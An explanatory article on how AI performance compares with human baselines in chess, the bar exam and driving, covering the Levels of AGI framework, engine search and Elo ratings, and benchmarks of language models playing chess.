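# Uneven AI Ability Across Tasks: Driving, the Bar Exam and Chess Compared with Human Performance

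## What do subhuman, human-level and superhuman mean?

How artificial intelligence (AI) systems compare with people varies widely by task. In chess, the IBM machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and today's chess programs are stronger than any human player. Large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text, pass the bar exam, the test that most American law graduates take before they may practise. For years, driving was the standard example of an everyday skill that machines lacked. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and their crash records can be compared with those of human drivers to judge which drive better. Each of these tasks is done by a different kind of system, and a chess program cannot sit a law exam, nor can the software in a driverless taxi play chess.

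Commentators sum up such results with three labels, each defined against a *human baseline*, which is a particular group of people together with their measured performance on the task. A system is *subhuman* at a task if its result falls below the baseline's range, *human-level* if it falls within that range, and *superhuman* if it falls above. These definitions leave a good deal open, and many disputes over whether an AI "beats humans" are about the choices someone made in applying them.

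### Four choices behind every label

Anyone who applies one of these labels has to choose a task, a measure, a human baseline and a system to test. In AI research, the task and the measure usually come together as a *benchmark*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", the ability that researchers want to measure. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one.

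*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. When construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model calculates with larger numbers. The competition may work well for the teenagers who enter it, but its scores can mislead when people use them to make a broader claim about a different kind of test-taker.

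The choice of baseline can change a result greatly even when the machine stays the same. People usually report bar exam results as a *percentile*, the percentage of a comparison group that a score beats. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score around the 90th percentile. Ethan Mollick's essay *Superhuman?* summarises a later re-examination that put the model in the 69th percentile of test takers overall and the 48th percentile of those who passed. The last two figures describe the same exam score and differ only in the comparison group. Mollick also uses "superhuman" more loosely than many people would, to mean better than most humans or most experts. On a generous baseline, that definition would cover GPT-4's exam result.

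AI results are often reported without a human baseline. Bean and colleagues, with 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 32.4% of the articles compared results with a human baseline. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores. Some baselines are assumed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contains a chart of AI and human scores in which people get 100% on household chores because the designers chose chores people routinely do. The assumption may be reasonable, but nobody tested it on a sample of people.

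A baseline also has to specify what equipment the people may use. In *Position*, which proposes a framework called Levels of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) suggest comparing a self-driving car with a person who has some driver assistance, because that is the realistic alternative. They consider a person driving without any modern safety aids a poor yardstick.

A machine's score also depends on what counts as part of the machine. A language model may have a calculator, a search engine or other programs, and its score partly depends on them. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, while giving people the same instructions, answer format and access to external tools. They acknowledge the awkward result that adding a tool can make a system count as more intelligent, as if a person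 became more intelligent when handed a calculator. For a chess program, the system includes the hardware and the time allowed per move. For a driverless car, it includes the sensors and the *operational design domain*, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its makers designed it to work.

### Three measures without a common scale

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which are based on past results and predict a player's score against other rated players. Bar examiners award points, which commentators convert into percentiles that rank a score among those of other test takers. For driverless cars, researchers count crashes per million rider-only miles (miles with no human at the wheel) and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. These measures have no common scale, so a lead of several hundred Elo points can't be equated with a halving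 of the crash rate.

The human baseline varies just as much. Chess programs are normally compared with the world champion, bar exam results with the people who sat the exam, and driverless cars with the average crash rate of human drivers. Driving comparisons use an average because crashes are so rare that one person's record is weak evidence of their skill, and that average includes drunk, exhausted and newly licensed drivers. A fleet could therefore crash less often than human drivers do on average and still crash more often than a sober, rested driver with twenty years' experience. Calling such a fleet superhuman would be defensible if the baseline is the average rate of all drivers, but it would be a much weaker claim than the one people make about chess programs.

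Some measures cannot register improvement beyond a certain point. A percentile stops at 100, whereas chess ratings can keep rising because programs can go on playing one another long after humans have dropped out. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that driving has a less obvious limit. In his view, automated cars already have fewer accidents than people, but because they obey the speed limit, nobody learns whether they would stay safer at much higher speeds. He also thinks accident counts probably cannot be used to distinguish a car that avoids crashes caused by other drivers from one that does not. On his account, a car could be slightly or enormously better than a human driver and have much the same record.

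Putting scores from different benchmarks on the same axis from 0 to 100 does not make them comparable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* charts medical diagnosis, graduate science questions, office work and household robots this way, but warns in its notes that each row is a comparison within one benchmark only.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to build a common scale. They want to grade each test question by the share of the world's population who would get it right. If that share is *p*, the level of the question is

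L = −log_B(p),

where B is a base they estimate separately for each ability. With B set at 10, a question that one person in ten can answer sits at level 1, and one that only one person in a thousand can answer sits at level 3. An AI that copes with questions up to some level then has a position relative to humanity as a whole, whichever test the questions came from. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, of course. Romero and colleagues start from published results of school and reasoning tests and ask a language model to adjust them for age, education, forgetting, health and so on. They report low errors for their best adjustments where they could check them, by predicting a full test sample from a subgroup of it. That is a real check, though a milder one than predicting the whole world. One result bears on uneven ability: on the recalibrated scales, current AI stands higher in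 knowledge, relative to people, than in other abilities. The method works on written questions, so it might one day take in the bar exam. It has no obvious place for a drive across town.

### The best AI for each task, or one AI for all

A *narrow system* is an AI built for one task, such as playing chess or driving. A *general-purpose model*, usually a large language model, is meant to handle many kinds of task. When people say that AI is brilliant at chess, decent at law and doubtful at driving, they are comparing the best systems for each task from across the industry. A single system's abilities can look quite different. For example, a language model that passes a law exam may play chess much worse than a dedicated chess program.

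The first comparison is useful for finding out which jobs machines can do, but it is a very poor guide to the breadth of any single machine. Ernest Davis, in a text published by the OECD, adds that programs carry their abilities over to neighbouring tasks differently than people do. Designers reasonably build a program around what computers are good at, so it may reach superhuman skill while mastering only one aspect of the problem. One can usually assume that a human expert also has the neighbouring skills, but there is no basis for assuming this of a narrow system.

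### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems separately on performance, meaning how well a system does compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that level of performance. They describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow AI | General AI (as of September 2023) |
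|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software (not AI) | Human workers reached through software (not AI) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
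| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue; AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | The chess program Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", but a later revision renamed it. "Skilled adults" are adults who have the relevant skill, so the framework compares a system's English prose only with that of people literate and fluent in English. "General" refers to a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Physical abilities add to a system's generality, but the framework does not require them, so a machine could qualify as a competent AGI without being able to drive.

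Chess fits these levels easily. Among narrow AI systems, Deep Blue is at Level 4 because it beat the champion in a match, and Stockfish is at Level 5, the highest level, because it plays better than any human.

The bar exam fits these levels less well. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 would make it Expert at the exam, while the 69th percentile would make it Competent. If the adults with the relevant skill are those who passed, the 48th percentile falls just short of Competent and leaves the model at Emerging, an odd label for a model that outscored nearly half the successful candidates. Each of these ratings covers only one task, whereas the rating of a general system depends on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of the time Emerging overall, but Competent at short essays and simple coding.

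For driving, they expect that "Level 5" cars would be Level 4 or 5 narrow AI. The first "Level 5" comes from a separate scale by SAE International, an engineering standards body, and means a car that can drive itself wherever and whenever a person could. Existing driverless taxis work only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions they are designed for, so this expectation does not cover them. Rating them would require knowing their percentile among skilled drivers, but crash statistics give only an average.

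Critics have challenged both axes of the framework. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of AGI, credits it with making generality explicit but finds that the step from percentiles to levels needs further specification. The bar exam illustrates this problem. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that "narrow" and "general" treat a matter of degree as yes-or-no, and they propose five degrees of generality instead. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a general system must master and how many. They guess at a very high percentage, though probably short of 100, since individual people's abilities are uneven too.

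Morris and two of the same colleagues have since joined Burnell and others in proposing a different baseline, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report a system's percentile for each of ten mental faculties. The change would matter little for driving, since most such adults in a country like the United States drive, but it would matter a great deal for chess and law. Most adults have never studied law, so a model that barely passed the bar exam would outrank nearly all of them. A sample of ordinary adults makes sense for the broad mental abilities Burnell and colleagues want to measure, but "skilled adults" remains the more informative comparison group for a professional skill.

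### Skills that no single score captures

Everything so far assumes that people can agree on how to measure the task. Some skills, such as persuasion, have no agreed measure, and for these "superhuman" may be too vague to be true or false. Mollick reports that people who debate with an AI are 87% more likely to come round to its assigned view than people who debate with an average human. That result is definite, but "superhuman at persuasion" is a much broader claim. It also matters how firmly people held the old view, how far they moved, whether they knew they were arguing with a machine, whether the machine had information about them, and whether they later acted on the new opinion. A system might win short debates with strangers but be useless at talking a friend out of a bad marriage, and the meaning of "persuasion" doesn't settle which of these should count.

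Naming the version solves the problem for any one experiment. But the label then applies only to that version, and readers tend to remember the label without the version.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools. Even a fixed reference point, it argues, would not help to define general intelligence, since human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of circumstances. This is a strong argument against "human-level intelligence" as a definition, but a much weaker one against "human-level on the bar exam, compared with those who passed in a given year", which specifies its reference point.

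The objection barely applies to chess, where the rules determine what a win is and the best human players are known. It applies partly to driving. A crash is fairly easy to define, but good driving also includes reaching the destination, not blocking an ambulance and understanding a police officer's wave, and a crash rate measures these poorly or not at all. A bar exam percentile is precise enough, but the objection applies when people infer from it that a system is "human-level at law." That claim is about as open-ended as one about persuasion, because law also involves clients, negotiation and judgment about what to leave out of a letter.

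## How far ahead of people are chess programs?

No human player has had a realistic chance against the best chess programs, usually called *engines*, for about twenty years. The size of the engines' lead is harder to measure, because strong players now rarely play them without a handicap.

### How a program chooses a move

A chess engine looks ahead by listing the legal moves in the current position, then the legal replies to each of them, then the replies to those. This branching structure is called a *game tree*. A typical position offers around 35 moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four by each side, gives about 35⁸ lines, or more than two trillion. No computer can follow the tree to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and applies an *evaluation function*, which turns a position into a number. By convention, a positive number favours White, and 1.0 is worth roughly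 a pawn. Older evaluation functions counted the pieces and made small adjustments for things like an exposed king.

The engine then works backwards from these numbers by a rule called *minimax*. White will choose the move that leads to the highest number and Black the move that leads to the lowest. Suppose White has three moves and Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | Evaluation after Black's first reply | Evaluation after Black's second reply | Value of White's move |
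|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop a bishop | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B: take a pawn | −2.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 |
| C: attack the queen | +2.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Taking the pawn could lead to the best position for White, scored at +4.0, but Black would choose the reply that leads to −2.0 instead. Each move is therefore worth the lowest number in its row, and White develops the bishop because its lowest number is the highest.

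*Alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer with less work. Move A scores +0.3. Black's first reply to move B leads to −2.0, so B can't be worth more than that, and the engine skips the other reply. It therefore evaluates five positions instead of six. The saving grows with depth. If the engine examines the best moves first, a search eight moves deep needs about three million final positions instead of two trillion. Much of the skill in writing an engine is therefore in guessing which moves to try first.

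Stopping a search at a fixed depth can also make an engine misjudge a position. If the search ends just after a queen has taken a defended pawn, the evaluation function counts the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen on the next move. Engines avoid this by following captures until the position is quiet, and they search forcing lines more deeply than others.

### From Deep Blue to a mobile phone

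IBM built Deep Blue to do this kind of search very fast. The version that played Garry Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 had 216 purpose-built chess chips and examined 50 to 100 million positions a second. It won the first game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at the normal tournament pace. Kasparov won the match 4–2. For the rematch in New York in May 1997, IBM used 480 improved chips, which raised the speed to 100 to 200 million positions a second. The new version also had an evaluation function with about 8,000 features. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

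That result was narrow, and six games are too few to show who was stronger. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position where analysts soon found what looked like a draw, and he lost the last one badly. He asked for another match, but IBM retired the machine. For several years afterwards, matches between champions and engines ended in ties.

Programs running on ordinary hardware settled the question of whether computers could outplay the best people. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a commercial program on a PC that searched about 8 million positions a second, less than a tenth of Deep Blue's speed. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone and searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10. Programmers had found so many ways to ignore bad moves and judge positions better that speed had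 become a poor guide to a program's strength.

### AlphaZero

Until 2017, people wrote the evaluation functions of the leading chess engines by hand. AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned its own by playing against itself, starting with the rules and no human games. For each position, its neural network estimated the result of the game and gave a probability for each legal move. At first, the network produced little better than random play. After each batch of games, training adjusted it to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its probabilities closer to the moves that AlphaZero's search had favoured. The improved network then produced better games to learn from.

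The search also differed from Deep Blue's. AlphaZero grew its tree one line at a time, and at each position it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average estimate from lines already explored through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a weighting factor. A move that the network likes gets early attention. As n grows the second term shrinks, so the move keeps that attention only if the results hold up. This selectivity let AlphaZero manage with about 60,000 positions a second, against some 60 million for Stockfish, the free engine it played.

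In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero had trained for nine hours, but this took a lot of computing power, since 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated its 44 million training games.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Both sides had a fixed minute per move, which made Stockfish's routines for budgeting time useless. The match also used a year-old version of Stockfish, with no library of openings and little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. DeepMind addressed most of these objections in 2018 with a 1,000-game match at three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move, on hardware like that of the main engine championship. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with an opening library. The complaint that the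 two programs ran on different kinds of processor remains unresolved, because nobody can say what an equal allowance of computing power would have been. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders could not repeat the match.

But volunteers copied the method to build Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that became Stockfish's main rival. In 2023 it was the first program to pass a rating of 3600 on the Swedish computer chess association's list, with 3610 after 297 games, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023).

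### Stockfish's small networks

In 2020 Stockfish's developers kept its alpha-beta search but replaced most of the handwritten evaluation with a small neural network called NNUE. The programmer Yu Nasu had devised this type of network for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Its input is a long list of yes-or-no entries describing which pieces stand on which squares. One move changes only a few entries, so the engine adjusts the sums from the previous position instead of recalculating the whole network. This makes the network fast enough to run millions of times a second on an ordinary processor.

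The newest version, Stockfish 19, adds network inputs for pairs of pawns. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong network from Leela, a rival program. Most of the progress, however, comes from volunteers who lend computer time to test small changes. For version 15, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200.

Chess programs are still improving. The Stockfish project claims gains of up to 50 rating points for Stockfish 16 over its predecessor, up to 46 each for versions 17 and 18, and up to 44 for version 19. These are best cases, so adding them together can overstate the total gain. The claimed gains from version 15 to version 18 add up to 142 points, but in a test by the programmer Ed Schröder, reported in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, version 15 scored 37.1% in 3,000 games against version 18, which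 corresponds to a gap of about 92 points.

### What a rating gap predicts

Chess ratings take their name from Arpad Elo, the physicist who designed the system. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91. After each game both ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score.

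Magnus Carlsen has the highest human rating, 2804, on the December 2026 list of FIDE, the international chess federation. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura follow at 2792, according to *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026), from the Bulgarian sports site Sportal.bg. Volunteers compile separate lists for engines by playing the programs against one another. In May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 on eight processors led the blitz list of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL, 2026), which draws on almost two million games, with a rating of 3792, plus or minus 10.

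Put into the formula, the difference of 988 points gives

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−988/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.0034) ≈ 0.997.

Carlsen could expect about a third of a point from 100 games. If he never won, that would mean one draw in every 148.

This calculation is less exact than it looks, because the result depends on the rating list. In *CEGT*, another volunteer list, Stockfish 18 running on a single processor ranked fourth with a rating of 3612 (Schüle, 2026). Pohl (2026), who runs his own list, rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3854.

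| List | Stockfish version | Rating | Lead over Carlsen | Games per Carlsen draw, if he never wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schüle, February 2026 | 18, one processor | 3612 | 808 | 53 |
| CCRL, May 2026 | 17.1, eight processors | 3792 | 988 | 148 |
| Pohl, January 2026 | 17.1 | 3854 | 1,050 | 211 |

The newer version has the lowest rating of the three. Hardware and the time allowed per move explain some of that, but the main reason is that the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every engine on a list would change none of its predictions, so the list's general level depends on where its keeper anchors it. Pohl sets Stockfish 17.1 at 3854 and rates the other engines relative to it. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because in his view engine chess has had no realistic human-scale numbers since the programs became superhuman.

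To join the human and engine scales properly, someone would need many rated games between people and engines, with results that are not all the same. Such games hardly exist now. Even the ratings that one group of testers publishes don't carry over from one pool to another. In its September 2026 update, Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports 4093 for Stockfish 18 at Fischer Random, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 3829 at Chess324, another shuffled variant. Nobody would conclude that the engine is 264 points better at Fischer Random. (On the Fischer Random list an engine called Reckless stands 8 points higher still, which is within the margin of error.)

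Ratings may also drift within a pool, so old and new ratings may not be comparable. In a forum discussion of CCRL's figures, *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)* (2025), De Billoëz suggested that an unchanged engine loses points as stronger programs join at the top. This is one user's impression, but such drift is a familiar weakness of rating systems.

The formula is also least reliable when the rating gap is very wide, because so few upsets occur to test it. FIDE long avoided the problem by treating any gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so a leading player gained 0.8 points for each win over a much weaker opponent. In 2025 it stopped applying this rule to top players. Nakamura then scored 5½ out of 6 at a Canadian tournament and lost 3.4 rating points, according to Sportal.bg's *Винсент Каймер за първи път влезе в топ 5 на световната ранглиста* (2025). A lead of 800 or 1,000 points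 is far larger than any that human tournaments test.

Draws cause a different distortion at the top of the engine lists. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and strong engines make few mistakes that another engine can exploit. In Schröder's test, Stockfish 18 drew 62% of its 27,000 games against other engines and lost 5%. Banks explained in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that frequent draws squeeze the top ratings together when testers start games from balanced openings. Engines may be approaching a practical limit on their ratings, although the scale has no formal maximum.

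Handicap games between people and programs offer a rougher but more direct check. In 2016 Nakamura, then among the world's best players, played four games against the engine Komodo, starting each with an advantage such as an extra pawn. He drew three and lost one. An extra pawn is often enough to win a game between grandmasters. Four games prove little about the exact size of the gap, and engines have become much stronger since.

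Chess programs are clearly stronger than the best human players, but how much stronger is uncertain. They are about 800 to 1,000 points ahead on the published rating lists, but that gap doesn't measure what would happen if Carlsen played one of them.

### Do a person and an engine together beat the engine?

Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a computer, and played a match of it against Veselin Topalov in 1998. Kasparov had just beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but the match with them ended 3–3 because the engines cancelled much of his advantage in calculation.

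In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win an online "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to how they managed their machines. He also wrote that Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, was no match in that event for a strong player with a laptop. The engines of that time misjudged some long-term plans, and a person could spot this, or notice when two engines disagreed and have them search deeper. By 2014 the advantage of human-engine teams had become less striking. Kevin Kelly reports that they won 53 games in a freestyle event that year, while engines alone won 42. That count doesn't isolate what the people added, since the teams could also pick their engines and hardware.

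People still repeat the claim that a person and an engine together beat an engine alone as though it were current, usually to make a point about work in general. Evidence from today's engines is indirect because the large freestyle tournaments have died out. To improve on an engine, a person has to overrule it and be right often enough to make up for the times when the engine was right. This is very hard over the board for someone rated 800 points or more below the engine. But engines still misjudge some blocked positions in which neither side can make progress, and a person may recognise these at a glance.

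A human partner has the best chance of helping an engine in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation's rules allow engines. Two players with good engines are usually evenly matched, so the great majority of games between leading players now end in draws, though skilled use of engines may still win an occasional game. At normal tournament speed, the 2005 result almost certainly no longer holds, and the person is more likely to weaken the engine's play than improve it.

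### The limits of a chess engine

Stockfish takes a chess position and outputs a move and an evaluation. It cannot play even draughts. AlphaZero's training method was more general, since DeepMind also used it for shogi and Go, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go. General-purpose language models can attempt all these games, though they may not play chess well.

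Even within chess, an engine's skill is narrower than a grandmaster's. The engine finds better moves, but it can't teach the game, explain why a plan failed or guess what a nervous opponent will do next, as a grandmaster usually can. Version 19 of Stockfish checks more strictly than earlier versions that the positions it receives are valid, and it prints an error message and shuts down if it receives an invalid one. A chess teacher shown a board with two white kings would instead ask which one was meant to be the queen.

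## How well do language models play chess?

Large language models can now play a full game of chess, and the best seem to play about as well as a good club player. They are still far weaker than the chess engine Stockfish. Their strength is hard to measure more precisely because published ratings for a single model can differ by a thousand points depending on who ran the test and how.

### Playing from text

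A language model playing chess has only the text that the tester sends it, whereas a chess engine generates its own list of legal moves. Some testers send the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes the board row by row, so "4P3" means four empty squares, a white pawn and three more empty squares. Others send the moves so far, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and the model has to work out where the pieces are. The model replies with a move such as "e7e5", which gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Nothing in the model prevents it from writing an illegal move.

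Language models are better at reading a chess board than at choosing legal moves. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) asked several models which piece stood on a given square. DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model* (one that writes out its working before it answers), was right every time. Given the whole position but no list of legal moves, it chose a legal move 82.5% of the time. That fell to 44.6% when it had to rebuild the position from a long conversation, roughly as a person does in blindfold chess. OpenAI's o3 fell less, from 98.0% to 86.9%. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, chose a legal move about 72% of the time in both conditions. Liu and colleagues found that it mostly reacted to the last move without reconstructing the board.

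### Beating an opponent that moves at random

In 2025 many language models could not reliably beat a program that picks its moves at random. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had each model play 30 games as Black against such a program. At each move the model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make its move. It lost the game if it gave three invalid replies in a row or took ten turns of conversation without moving.

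Only reasoning models scored above 50% against an opponent that moved at random. The other models checkmated this opponent in 0.7% of their games on average, lost 71.9% by failing to follow the instructions, and were rarely checkmated. o3 won all its games at medium reasoning effort.

Kolasani and colleagues then matched the stronger models against Komodo's Dragon engine, set to weak levels whose approximate Chess.com ratings are known. At low effort, o3 had a rating of 758, somewhat above the average player's 611.

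Against a level rated 750, o3 scored 71.9%, which by the Elo formula would put it at about 910. Its overall estimate was only 758, so it must have done worse than expected against the weaker levels. This is probably because Kolasani and colleagues counted timeouts and malformed replies as losses, so o3 could lose to even a very weak opponent.

### Why the ratings disagree

Other tests of o3 gave very different ratings. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, opened its Game Arena with a contest between eight language models. The models played from text, with no tools and no checking of their moves. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and the runner-up, Grok 4, 1395, based on more than 40 games per pairing. A columnist in The Spectator called the play "woeful", but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than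 in disqualification for illegal moves. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the top two places by February 2026.

Liu and colleagues had 13 models play more than 800 games in four modes. One mode banned written reasoning, one allowed it, one required it, and the fourth was blindfold chess. Their opponents included a random mover and Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players. An independent project, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, has models play one another and several engines with known ratings on the free chess site Lichess.

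| Test | o3's rating | Random mover's rating | Help with legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues (low effort) | 758 | −122 | List on request |
| Kaggle, from Chessdom | 1686 | Not given | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 1948 | 1524 | None for o3 |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | 1334 | 400 | One retry |

As with the engine lists, the ratings differ partly because the scales start at different points. Liu and colleagues started every player at 1500 and adjusted the ratings from the results, so even a player that chooses moves at random has a rating that would be good for many human club players. Maia-1100 is rated 2220 on their list but about 1600 on Lichess.

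Moving the rating scales up or down doesn't make the results agree, though, because the gap between o3 and the random mover is 880 points in the first test, 934 in the last and only 424 in Liu and colleagues' test. The tests used different opponents, effort settings for o3 and rules for failed replies.

A model's results also depend on the prompt. In the standard test, OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3% against an opponent that moves at random. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, the same model scored 96.7% against the same opponent.

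### How much do illegal moves cost?

Even a small error rate per move adds up over a game. If 99.5% of a model's moves are legal and the errors are independent, the chance that it plays 40 legal moves in a row is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. Roughly one game in five would contain an illegal move. A person who knows the rules seldom makes one.

*ChessBench* (2026), an article that Anthropic's model Claude wrote about the benchmark of that name, treats illegal moves as the central problem. The benchmark's "coherence" score is a model's share of legal moves multiplied by its share of games without an illegal move. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has the best score, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contain an illegal move. The article attributes that figure to "the best model", but Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rating, 1149. Its coherence is 0.810, so it could lose up to 19% of its games through illegal moves.

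According to the article, the models play weakly because they don't keep an adequate picture of the board. That causal link is doubtful. A player who would otherwise score 50% against equal opponents, but forfeits 19% of games for illegal moves, scores 40.5%. This lowers the player's rating by about 67 points, far less than the gap between a novice and a master. However, a model that misreads the board may also make legal blunders, which a count of illegal moves would miss.

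The article's main evidence is that a version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of them. Even with the list, it failed to make a legal move more than a quarter of the time. It didn't need to work out the rules in those cases, so some of the trouble must lie in following instructions or in the format of the reply.

Kolasani and colleagues' results also show that such a list helps. With the board in FEN both times, removing the list lowered o4-mini's score from 95.0% to 86.7% and that of xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 63.3% to 36.7%. The paper's main text contradicts this by reporting that o4-mini did better without the list, but that comparison also changed the format in which the model received the board.

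### The newest models

The only substantial results for the models of late 2026 come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. These are its figures for November 2026:

| Model and effort setting | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 | 99.8% |
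| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1783 | 1410–2156 | 4 | 98.7% |

Most of these ratings are based on few games, and Claude Opus 5.5 played only four, too few to judge its strength with much confidence. GPT-6 Astra's rating is more reliable and corresponds to a FIDE rating of roughly 1760, according to a conversion based on a survey of players. Liu and colleagues found no model that could beat Maia-1100, but Astra is now rated 368 points above it. The leading models are at human level compared with people who play rated games online, and probably better than the average player in that group, but they are weaker than grandmasters, who usually have FIDE ratings of 2500 or more. People might also do better against the models than these engines do, since a person who notices a recurring weakness can steer the game towards it.

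The strongest engine in this pool, Eubos, has a fixed rating of 2357. It has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other. Stockfish is much stronger than Eubos.

Newer models have not always played better. At high effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 is rated 1430, while GPT-5.5, released five months later, is rated 378. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 1587. Each rating is based on at least 23 games, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

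Other 2026 tests differ on both the order of the models and their level of play. GPT-5.5 is 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on ChessBench, but more than 1,500 points behind at any effort setting in the Lichess-based project. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 1869 on another leaderboard and 1511 on the updated version of Kolasani and colleagues' test.

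### Chess data, architecture and time to think

The idea that some models play better because their makers added chess games to the training data goes back to 2023. That September, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for continuing text. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, pointed out that until then, learning programs had needed to be designed for chess to play it well. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still rated 1643 in the Lichess-based project, ahead of o3. GPT-3.5-turbo, the chat model of the same generation, is rated −500.

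Willison (2024) pointed to an OpenAI paper according to which GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. He thought this explained why only OpenAI's models had played chess with any skill. But GPT-4 has a rating of 6 in the Lichess-based project, so training on these games was not enough to make it play well.

*Rauno's Shortform* lists four explanations that the blogger Dynomight proposed for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's success. Its training data may have included more chess games than other models' did. Training a model to follow instructions may destroy a skill it already had. The details of the network may matter, or different kinds of training data may compete. Willison describes experiments in which models improved a great deal after seeing three examples of the task, or when they repeated all the earlier moves before choosing the next one. This suggests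 that the models had some skill that ordinary prompts didn't bring out.

More chess data could also explain sudden improvements from one model to the next. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo solved 22.9% of 1,000 puzzles and its successor GPT-4o solved 50.1%. But better general reasoning or *contamination*, where test questions or close copies appear in the training data, could have the same effect.

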